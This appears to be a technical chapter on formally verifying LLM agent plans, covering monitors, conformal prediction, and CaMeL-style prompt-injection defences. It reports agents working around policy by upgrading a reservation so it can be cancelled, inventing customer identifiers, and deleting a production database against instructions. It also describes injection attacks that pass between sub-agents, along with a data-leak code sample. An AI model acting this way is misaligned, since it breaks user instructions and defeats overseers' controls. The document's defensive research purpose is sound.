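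When a model has to name something, it helps to restrict the type of its output. A model that may return any string can return the name of a stranger's account. If the software instead gives it a list of the customer's own three orders and accepts only a position in that list, the model can still select the wrong order but never another person's.

Suppose an agent forwards delivery instructions to a courier, and a customer has written that she can't reach the door because of an operation. If the agent forwards her text whenever a classifier returns "not sensitive", a wrong verdict discloses the medical detail. The agent can instead send only the address and one of a few standard instructions, such as "leave with a neighbour", so that her wording never reaches the courier, whatever the classifier returns. The choice of instruction could still reveal something about her, so the list should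 contain only instructions that the shop would be willing to disclose.

A learned world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If it replaces the contract for send_refund, it could predict anything after the call, including that the total hasn't changed. Every later step that relies on the total loses its proof. Dantas and colleagues warn more generally that verification may run on an inaccurate formal model. The world model is still useful for finding a promising plan quickly. If no contracts exist, the agent can read the real state again before each irreversible call, but it has no proof that the whole plan will work.

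A plan needs a branch for each outcome of a learned robot skill, as it does for a payment that may time out. After "grasp the cup", it needs one branch for when the robot holds the cup and another for when it doesn't. A fixed controller that keeps the arm inside a marked area provides a coarse frame condition, since nothing outside the area can move unless the robot throws or pushes something out of it. Checking with a camera whether the robot holds the cup may require another learned component, so a pressure sensor in the gripper is often better.

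### Answers that software can check

Some failures disappear once the plan checks the answer before using it. Let C(x, y) be a condition that ordinary code can evaluate. If the software rejects every answer that violates C, the test becomes

y :∈ {t ∈ T : C(x, t)}

and the proof may use C. The condition that He and colleagues put on a language model's choice of flights, at least one and each with enough seats, is of this kind.

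That condition doesn't include the requested cabin, although the instruction to the model does, so it covers the cabin only if the "seats" field counts seats in that cabin alone. It also doesn't require the flights to come from the search results, so a model that invents a flight with 300 seats satisfies it. The proof remains valid because it uses only what the condition states, but a developer who wants real flights has to add that every chosen flight appears in the results.

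"The goods are damaged" has no such condition, and a program that could test for damage would make the model unnecessary. A traveller's reason for cancelling a flight raises a similar problem. In a longer version of the airline plan by He and colleagues, a traveller with insurance may cancel at any time if the variable *reason* is "health" or "weather". The plan takes this variable as an input, and no tool checks it. Under the any-value test, every insured traveller can reach the cancellation, because "health" is one of the possible values. The airline could check "weather" against a record of storms at the airport, but to check "health" it would need a doctor's note and a way to authenticate it.

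### The refund proof relative to the classifier

To see what the refund proof needs, add the damage classifier to the plan as an event of its own:

```
Assess                          (new)
  when  step = assess
  then  verdict :∈ {yes, no}
        step := pay

Pay                             (refines Refund)
  when  step = pay
        verdict = yes
        refunded + a ≤ paid
        a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved
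  then  refunded := refunded + a
        approved := approved \ {(o, a)}
        step := done
```

The specification allows a refund only if *o* is in *damaged*, but the plan tests the verdict. One obligation therefore fails:

Pay, damage, GRD: given verdict = yes, show o ∈ damaged

The developer can add the missing link as an invariant, K: verdict = yes ⇒ o ∈ damaged. This proves the obligation for Pay, but Assess must now establish K:

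Assess, K, INV: for v ∈ {yes, no}, show v = yes ⇒ o ∈ damaged

This is false when the lamp is intact and the verdict is "yes". As with the clerk's refund, the new invariant moves the failure to the event that causes it. Adding more invariants cannot help, because the model does not connect the verdict to the lamp.

The developer can assume that every "yes" is correct. All the obligations then hold, but the certificate must list the assumption. A wrong "no" doesn't affect this proof, because it only makes the agent refuse a refund. It would, however, break a rule against unjustified refusals.

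Alternatively, the shop can change the rule to "The agent gives refunds only for goods that the classifier has assessed as damaged." The plan satisfies this rule even if the classifier is inaccurate. This guarantee is valid but weaker, and the shop's owner should know that the classifier's output now defines what counts as damage.

A spending cap gives a stronger result. Let *unchecked* be the total that the agent has paid today on the classifier's verdict alone. Each such payment, of amount a, has the guard unchecked + a ≤ 500, and a person must inspect the goods before the agent pays anything beyond the cap. The invariant unchecked ≤ 500 then holds for every possible verdict. So if the inspectors are right, the shop loses at most 500 a day on intact goods, even if the classifier is always wrong. The gateway must update the total in the same indivisible action as the payment, or two agents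 could both spend the last 50.

### What a 2% error rate implies

If the assumption about the classifier can't be certain, a developer may want to state how likely it is to hold. Suppose the classifier is wrong in 2% of cases and a plan relies on 20 of its judgements. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If each of the 20 judgements really has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 20 × 2% = 40%. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the errors aren't independent.

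| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 0.4 |
| Never two in the same plan | 40% | 0.4 |
| Always all 20 together | 2% | 0.4 |

When the plan in the last row fails, all 20 judgements are wrong, even though correlation makes that row look safest. This can happen if a new glaze has fine lines that look like cracks. The classifier then approves a refund for every lamp in the range, and the shop may not notice until it has paid hundreds of refunds.

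Correlated errors also make a second classifier less useful. Suppose the agent pays only if two classifiers both return "damaged", and each wrongly returns "damaged" for 2% of intact goods. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about an intact item in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 2% of cases. Two models trained on similar photographs may well make similar mistakes, so the developer has to measure how often both are wrong on the same item.

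The 2% may also describe the wrong kind of error. If 98% of customers' claims are genuine, a classifier that always returns "damaged" has an error rate of 2%, yet it approves every false claim. The relevant figure for safety is the share of intact goods that the classifier calls damaged, and that is uncertain too. Two errors in a test of 100 intact items are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent judgements of intact goods is 77%.

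The classifier's average error rate on typical photographs is of little use against a dishonest customer, who can look for an unusual one. If each new photograph of an intact lamp has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 64%. The customer can then reuse that photograph or share it with others. Limits on attempts and spending help because neither relies on the classifier.

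### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues developed perception contracts for vehicles that steer by camera. The researchers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the perception error stays within certain bounds, then collect evidence that the error stays within them.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the perception module is a function *h*. It takes the true state *x* and the environment *e*, such as the light and the weather, and returns an estimate. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, and E′ is the set of environments that the claim covers. A perception contract M gives a set of allowed estimates for each state. It has to satisfy two conditions:

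1. For every *x* in R and *e* in E′, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. If the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the vehicle stays in R.

The second condition is the any-value test with M(x) in place of the whole type. Only the first condition involves the neural network, so one can prove the second by ordinary means.

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the principle with the example of an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 below the limit never speeds. The same reasoning justified using a cached total in the refund plan, since the total could be too high but never too low.

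The approach has produced proofs for lane keeping and automated landing, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) works through case studies of vision-based landing. According to Nautilus, in early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing was planning a trial on an experimental aircraft. These teams build the contracts from data, so the evidence for the first condition is statistical. Mitra describes this evidence in the Nautilus article as a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network meets the bounds. The claim does not cover a vehicle in fog thicker than anything in E′.

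Perception contracts suit measurable errors. A car can keep an extra half metre from the edge of the lane, but a verdict of "damaged" or "intact" has no equivalent margin. If the contract allows only "intact" for intact goods, it assumes that the classifier never calls them damaged. If it allows both verdicts, it permits any error on those goods. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* works backwards from an observation to the set of states that could have produced it, then applies a risk heuristic to that set. Under a contract that allows both verdicts, goods judged "damaged" might still be intact, so a cautious agent would have to refuse every refund. A shop could use a margin only if it defined damage by a measurement, such as a crack at least 20 millimetres long. With a camera accurate to 3 millimetres, the agent would then give refunds for cracks that measure 23 millimetres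 or more.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model return a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the shop has *n* past cases for which it knows the right answer. For each case, it computes a score, for example 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. To allow an error rate of α, it takes the *k*-th smallest score as its threshold, where

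k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and α = 2%, this is the 98th smallest. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 98%.

The agent can then pay if the set contains only "damaged" and ask a person if it also contains "intact". But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it has the same flaw as the overall error rate. If 98% of claims are genuine, a method that always returns only "damaged" meets the guarantee. The shop should therefore calibrate on intact goods alone, which limits the share of intact goods for which the set omits "intact". For α = 2%, this takes at least 49 refund claims for intact goods. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the set must always include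 "intact".

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask for Help*. The language model proposes several next actions, and the method discards the unlikely ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person for help. For plans with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the sequence without adding up the error rates of single steps. With a union bound, the shop would need α = 0.1% for each of 20 separate judgements of intact goods to keep the total error bound at 2%, and so at least 999 intact examples.

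This is a good way to decide when an agent should ask for help, and it works with any model that can score its answers. But it doesn't discharge a proof obligation. The guarantee lapses when new cases differ from the old ones, which happens once customers learn which photographs succeed. It also holds only on average across cases, so the classifier may be wrong about most mirrors while being right about nearly all lamps.

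### Probabilistic refinement

Ordinary refinement has no place for "correct in 98% of cases". Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver extended the refinement calculus to programs with probabilities. In their version, a program refines another if it does at least as well in every respect that the other guarantees. Suppose the specification of the damage classifier is:

whatever happened before, the verdict is correct with probability at least 0.98

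Suppose the specification requires each of a classifier's verdicts to be correct with a probability of at least 0.98. A classifier that achieves 0.99 refines this specification, but one that achieves 0.97 does not. If a plan needs 20 correct verdicts and the classifier's errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are correct is at least 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

This is the figure from the independent case, but instead of independence the calculation requires the bound of 0.98 to hold after every possible history, including one in which the previous ten verdicts were wrong or the customer has already tried 50 photographs. A test set can't establish this, because it measures an average. If the developer has only the average, the union bound applies and the guarantee falls to 60%.

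Probabilistic refinement is a sound way to carry error rates through a plan with branches and loops, and to compare designs. It can show, for instance, that cutting a plan from 20 judgements to 5 lowers its union bound from 40% to 10%. It doesn't supply the error rates, and it can't turn a measured average into a bound that holds against an attacker.

### Proving properties of the network itself

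The remaining remedy is to prove something about the classifier directly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the task in its usual form. Given a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) ∉ S

This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually compute a region that contains all possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. The property holds if this region doesn't overlap S, but otherwise the result may be inconclusive.

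Neural network verification has an annual competition in which the organisers run each team's verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks of very different sizes. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on four of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
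|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16. But language models are transformers, and GPT-3 is more than two million times as large as the transformers in the third row. Those have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The designers also removed images that a simple method could verify, which left the hard cases. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 properties. However, the designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark can't expose false claims, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

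*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the size of a real language model by computing guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The bounds cover attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs parts of its input. They hold for single early layers and small changes to a few sample inputs, and do not cover the text that GPT-2 produces.

Besides dealing with the network's size, someone has to write down the property to be proved. This is possible for collision avoidance because the network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of aircraft. For images, the property is usually that a small change to the pixels doesn't change the answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is right, and the vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A classifier could be provably stable around a photograph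 of an intact lamp that it calls damaged.

The sentence classifiers are the closest to what an agent needs. They recognise, for example, when a customer asks whether they are talking to a machine or asks for medical advice. For each sentence, the researchers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It found a wrong answer in 61% of the boxes, although the researchers had trained the classifiers to prevent this. Some of these errors may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs for the other 39% don't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, so a new paraphrase could land outside the box.

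Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, is largely the work of Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If a certificate relies on such a tool's unchecked "proved" answer, the tool's correctness becomes another assumption. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers output proofs, which a small separate program could then check.

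The number of possible inputs is another obstacle when a model reads text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a restricted structure. An agent's developer can sometimes provide this by replacing the free-text complaint with a form that has four types of damage, three types of goods and an "arrived late" checkbox. The developer can then run the model on all 24 combinations, have a person correct the answers, and store the results in a table, so the agent no longer needs the model for that decision.

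## Learned components that change the plan after it is checked

A certificate covers only the plan that the checker examined, but some learned components later change which tool calls the agent makes. A damage classifier can't add a step to the refund plan, even if it returns the wrong verdict.

| Learned component | What runs | What remains of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that picks each action after seeing the last result | Whatever the agent picks | There never was one, because there was no plan to prove. |
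| Executor that may deviate | The plan up to the first deviation, then the executor's own choices | It covers the calls before the deviation. A new proof can cover the rest. |
| Replanner | The start of the old plan, then a new plan | It covers the start. A new proof can cover the rest. |
| Memory that the planner reads | A different plan next time | It is intact, because the checker examines each new plan. |
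| Skill that the agent rewrites | The old plan with new code inside one step | It is void until someone proves the new code against the old contract. |
| Sub-agent | The calls that the sub-agent picks | It is void unless software holds the sub-agent to its contract. |
| Model that obeys text in its data | The calls that the text's author wants | It covers the calls before the model read the text. |

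A partly executed plan keeps its safety guarantee because any safety violation appears in a finite trace. If no complete trace of the plan breaks a safety rule, no prefix of one does. As soon as the executor departs from the plan, it loses the guarantees about how execution ends, including the plan's postcondition and any required follow-up actions.

A skill is a procedure that an agent writes for itself and stores for reuse. If the agent improves its refund skill so that it also sends a voucher, the plan that calls the skill doesn't change, but the plan's proof relied on a frame condition that doesn't include vouchers. A certificate should therefore record the exact version of every skill, and the executor should refuse to run any other. If a new version meets the old contract, monotonicity preserves the rest of the proof. A remembered tip can also prompt a call outside the plan, so an executor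 that reads the agent's memories should be treated like one that may deviate.

### Strict and guided execution

The easiest way to prevent deviation from the plan is to have an ordinary program run it. Soteria uses a language model instead, and provides two ways to control that model.

In strict mode, only the plan's own transitions may fire. In an example from He and colleagues, the corrected airline plan has reached the check for flown flights, but the model tries to cancel the reservation instead. Soteria blocks the call and lists the permitted actions, and the model then makes the check. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans, so it doesn't need a monitor for the policy.

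In guided mode, the model receives the plan as a flowchart that loses branches as results rule them out. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that cancels it disappears. The model may still call any tool, and a run-time monitor blocks only calls that would break a rule.

Strict mode and guided mode differ when a customer writes, "Cancel reservation RES123 and also look up reservation RES456," and the model tries to look up RES456 just before the cancellation. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan allows only the cancellation at that point. Guided mode allows it because no rule forbids it, so the customer gets both things she asked for.

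The lookup doesn't damage the proof, because it refines "do nothing": it changes nothing that the remaining steps rely on. An extra call of this kind leaves the certificate valid unless a rule limits the number of calls or who may see the data. A call that does change something those steps rely on may invalidate the certificate, and guided mode doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of call.

In one of He and colleagues' traces, an agent without enforcement upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy doesn't permit this workaround. But Soteria's formal rule on eligibility accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, so it would not stop an agent that upgraded a reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it. Strict mode prevents any upgrade that isn't in the plan.

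In strict mode, if a call fails, for instance because of a network timeout, the model stays at the same step and may try again. Retrying is fine for a lookup but not for a payment, which the proof counted only once.

### What a monitor can enforce

Before each call, Soteria's monitor adds the call to the trace and evaluates the safety rules on the extended trace. If a rule fails, the monitor blocks the call. After an approved call, it records the tool's output and evaluates any rule that depends on that output. These checks use actual values and don't need a prover, so they take very little time.

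This works for safety rules because a violation happens at a particular call, and if the monitor refuses that call, the trace still obeys the rule. It works only when the monitor controls the call that would cause the violation. In the refund race, for example, an agent's monitor can't stop a clerk who uses another system.

A monitor cannot use blocking to enforce a required follow-up action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because the violation is a missing call. It can refuse to accept the task as finished until the file is read, but the file server may be down by then. Such rules therefore require checking, before the write, that every path the plan can take leads to the read.

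Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, tested the value of checking plans before execution, using an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules and a faulty plan for each. A model checker rejected all seven plans, while a check on each call based only on where the data came from caught one.

The comparison overstates the need to check plans in advance. Four of the six missed plans contain a forbidden call, such as isolating a computer without approval or before opening a ticket. A monitor that remembers earlier calls could block all four. Only the other two plans omit a required step, either isolating a computer or resolving or escalating a ticket after opening it. Checking in advance still saves work on the first four, because a monitor might block the isolation only after a long investigation.

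### Certifying again from the current state

An agent may need a new plan because a tool failed, the executor deviated or the customer changed her mind. Soteria writes a new one at every turn of a conversation. The calls already made form a fixed trace τ, and the new proof has to show that

for every trace ρ of the new plan, τ followed by ρ satisfies the specification

A proof about ρ alone isn't enough for rules that depend on history, such as "pay at most once".

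Suppose an order cost 120, the shop had already refunded 40, and the agent has just refunded another 50. The customer then reports a second fault and asks for 30 more. The new proof can start from some of the old facts.

| Fact from the old plan | Does it still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| refunded ≤ paid | Yes | Every permitted event preserves it, including the clerk's. |
| paid = 120 | Yes | Nothing changes it. |
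| The agent refunded 50 on this order. | Yes | The past doesn't change. |
| refunded ≥ 90 | Yes | Refund totals only rise. |
| refunded = 90 | Not necessarily | A clerk may have made another refund. |
| An approval for 60 is unused. | Not necessarily | A clerk may have used it. |
| step = pay ⇒ held = a | No | It refers to the old plan's steps. |

The new plan therefore has to work for any total from 90 to 120. The proof succeeds if the gateway rechecks the limit as it pays, because the payment of 30 then goes through if there is room and is refused otherwise. The new plan also has to use or release any money the old plan left on hold, and read back any file that the agent wrote but never read back.

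Invariants carry over only if every action so far satisfied its guard. If an executor ran without a monitor, or a tool violated its contract, the shop may already have refunded 180 on this order. A proof that assumed refunded ≤ 120 would then start from a false statement, from which anything follows. The agent should check the invariants against the records before relying on them.

A fact can become out of date even if nobody changes the database. Suppose an airline booking is 23.5 hours old when the agent checks it, and the customer takes an hour to confirm the cancellation. Soteria's rule requires an earlier call that returned a booking age of 24 hours or less, but it doesn't require that call to be recent, so the old answer still satisfies it. Either the rule needs to limit the age of the answer, or the cancellation tool has to check the booking's age itself.

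The encoding by He and colleagues starts each proof with an empty log of calls. This is cautious for a rule such as "check before cancelling", because the new plan has to repeat the check. But it is unsound for a limit on total payments, because the proof leaves out earlier ones. As with sub-plans, the monitor then has to provide the guarantee.

Irreversible actions limit what a new proof can guarantee. Suppose the airline agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the last seat on the new one has gone. No plan can now guarantee that she gets the new flight or keeps the old reservation, so the agent can certify only a weaker goal, such as giving her a refund and transferring her to staff. The new certificate should state that the goal has changed. If the agent has already broken a safety rule, no continuation can satisfy that rule, because the violation stays in the trace. A new proof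 can still show, for example, that the agent will make no further refunds.

Replanning on the live system can cause harm, since each failed attempt may leave side effects that the next one repeats. To avoid this, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built an agent called Randori that first runs its plan against an artificial state and repairs errors there. It calls the real tools only when the plan works. A real tool can still return something that the artificial state didn't include.

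### Keeping untrusted text out of the control flow

A replanner that reads web pages, emails or error messages may obey instructions hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent such text from adding steps to a plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python.
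2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' answers in variables that the privileged model never reads.
3. If the program needs something from free text, such as an email address, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and can check policies on this information before each call.

Hidden text can therefore change a value but can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. This helps certification because the program that the checker examines is the one that runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' checker works on CaMeL's programs and could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies before execution. The others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file when the agent uses it.

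#### Steering between branches

Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs. A safety proof covers every branch, so an attacker who picks one can't break a proved rule, but he can pick the permitted branch that suits him best.

This matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need many alternatives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for ordinary tools. About half of their steps are fallbacks that don't execute in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models.

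Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they reran CaMeL with its policy checks off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. CaMeL wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent called. A checker that requires every path to obey the specification would reject this program unless the specification allowed all those calls.

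#### Sub-agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents call one another. In their example, a user asks an orchestrating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One sub-agent reads the database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator puts the summary into its request to the sub-agent that sends messages. That sub-agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds the email to its plan.

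Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with 949 attacks for each model and design:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
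| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large earlier test, attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every frontier model tested. The main argument for multi-CaMeL is that its design doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

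#### The cost in completed tasks

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

These tests protected only control flow and applied no policies on data. Adding policies can reduce task completion much further. In Garby and colleagues' rerun on 16 banking tasks, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% with policies off, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them on. The sample is small, but Nikolaou and colleagues also found that CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of 97 ordinary tasks run without attacks.

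Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. It does better partly because its program may declare in advance that a particular untrusted value is acceptable. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that asked the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking how data flows can't show whether such a payment is legitimate, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

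#### Leaks through steps that don't run

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of the following kind, where the balance is secret:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 1,000, the program skips the line that sets *rich* to False. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so *rich* still counts as public and the email goes out. A monitor that tracks only the current run can't detect that *rich* would have had a different value if the balance were lower. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

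### Switching to a verified fallback

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent needs a safe next action. In Soteria, the model looks for another branch in the plan. If there is none, it uses its own reasoning to choose further calls, with no proof that they will help complete the task.

Control engineers have an older solution, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from. For the refund agent, the verified controller could be a short program that releases any money on hold, opens a case for the staff and sends the customer a standard reply.

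Let R be the set of states from which this fallback is proved to finish without breaking the specification. The monitor allows a call only if every result that the tool's contract permits leaves the system in R. It blocks any other call and may start the fallback. Other people's actions must not take the system out of R either, or the fallback could fail.

This lets the monitor account for some later consequences of an action, even when the agent has no plan. Suppose the airline's fallback must never leave a customer without a flight. Cancelling her old reservation before she has a new one leads to a state outside R, since the fallback can't guarantee her a seat. The monitor therefore blocks the cancellation until the agent has booked the new flight.

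The monitor's drawback is that it also refuses risky calls that would have turned out well. The fallback has to be an ordinary program with proved steps, because a language model could depart from its instructions, just like the executor it replaces.

### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe calls doesn't necessarily produce safe, completed tasks. The best-known evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models in 2,970 conversations on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. In one design the agent acted freely, while in two others a verifier could reject each action and ask for a revision. One of these verifiers also had the policy in its prompt.

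| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

"Unsafe success" means that the agent completed the task but broke a rule. Safe success stayed below 5% in every setting except one, where the verifier without the policy reached 5.3%. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed on retail tasks.

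Safe success was just as rare without a verifier, so this result does not show that blocking destroys success, although it is often misread that way. The "tax" in the title refers to token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high for agents with a verifier.

The 94.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the verifier had stopped nearly all forbidden calls, unsafe successes on retail tasks should have fallen sharply, but they hardly changed. The verifier probably missed many of the violations the researchers' audit later found, most of which involved invented identifiers. In one conversation, a customer didn't want to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether an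 identifier came from a tool. They recommend using a program to check this.

The design also accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections, even if that proposal was unsafe. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it explains little. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

Soteria's results seem to show the opposite, since safe success rose. Much of the difference comes from the models. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 already completed about half of the airline and retail tasks safely. Another difference is that Soteria's monitor is a program that evaluates formulas, traces where identifiers came from if a rule requires it, and keeps blocking a forbidden call however often the agent retries it. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark and different rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

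He and colleagues' own baselines allow a fairer comparison, because they used the same models and tasks. Three of them blocked calls without giving the agent a verified plan:

| Model and tasks | No enforcement | Blocking without a plan | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 40.0–50.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 50.0–56.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 15.8–19.3% | 35.1% |
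| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 29.8–38.6% | 90.4% |

Blocking alone helped on some airline tasks but reduced safe success on retail tasks, by up to 17 percentage points for Opus. Adding a plan turned this loss into a gain, probably because the plan gives the agent a next step after a refusal. The experiment doesn't establish that the plan has to be proved. Soteria's ablation added the monitor last, so He and colleagues never tested the monitor with an unproved plan.

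## Judging a claim that an agent's plans are certified safe

A seller may call an agent's plans "formally verified" whether a solver has proved every obligation or a program has only checked the syntax of some formulas. To tell the difference, an assessor has to examine the certificate's specification, proofs and assumptions, then what the agent executed and what happened as a result.

### Six questions for the assessor

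The order of these questions matters, because a fault in the specification affects every proof that uses it.

1. Who validated the specification, and when did it last change? Dantas and colleagues advise teams to treat a specification like code, with version control, tests and peer review. If it changed during the evaluation, the test tasks helped to write the rules.
2. Which obligations did a checker prove, and which did a model merely assert? The assessor should get the full list of obligations and axioms and run the checker again. It also helps to delete a required safety check from a certified plan. If the checker still accepts the plan, the proof doesn't cover that check.
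3. How did the developers test the tool contracts? The tests should include declined calls, timeouts, side effects and changes by other people. Someone should repeat them whenever the provider updates a tool.
4. What runs when a proof fails? The logs should show how many plans had no certificate and what the agent did in those cases.
5. Is the checked plan what executes? The assessor can compare the file that the checker read with the one that the executor received, then search the traces for calls that the plan doesn't contain.
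6. Did anyone measure harm independently of the specification? The measure must be able to detect a harm that no rule mentions.

### How RefineAct works

RefineAct is a useful test case because it applies refinement calculus to agents and measures harm separately. Batole and colleagues designed it for agents that receive an instruction but no formal policy. They cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database, although the user had forbidden destructive changes without permission. RefineAct derives a specification from the user's instruction and checks each action against it.

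In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini translates the instruction into a single fact in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules that can be queried. For the paper's example, "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000," the fact contains the goal *transfer_money*, the recipient, the amount, the threshold of 1,000 and a safety label, *balance_check*. If the Prolog interpreter finds a syntax error, the model may try again up to three times.

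In the second stage, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 turns the goal into steps. It works with two rules from the refinement calculus: splitting a goal at a midpoint, and replacing a subgoal with a tool that achieves it. The steps form a chain, because each precondition is the postcondition of an earlier step:

| Step | Tool call | Precondition | Postcondition | Needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
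| 1 | check_balance | none | balance_known(B) | no |
| 2 | transfer_money to Alice, 500 | balance_known(B) | transfer_complete | yes |

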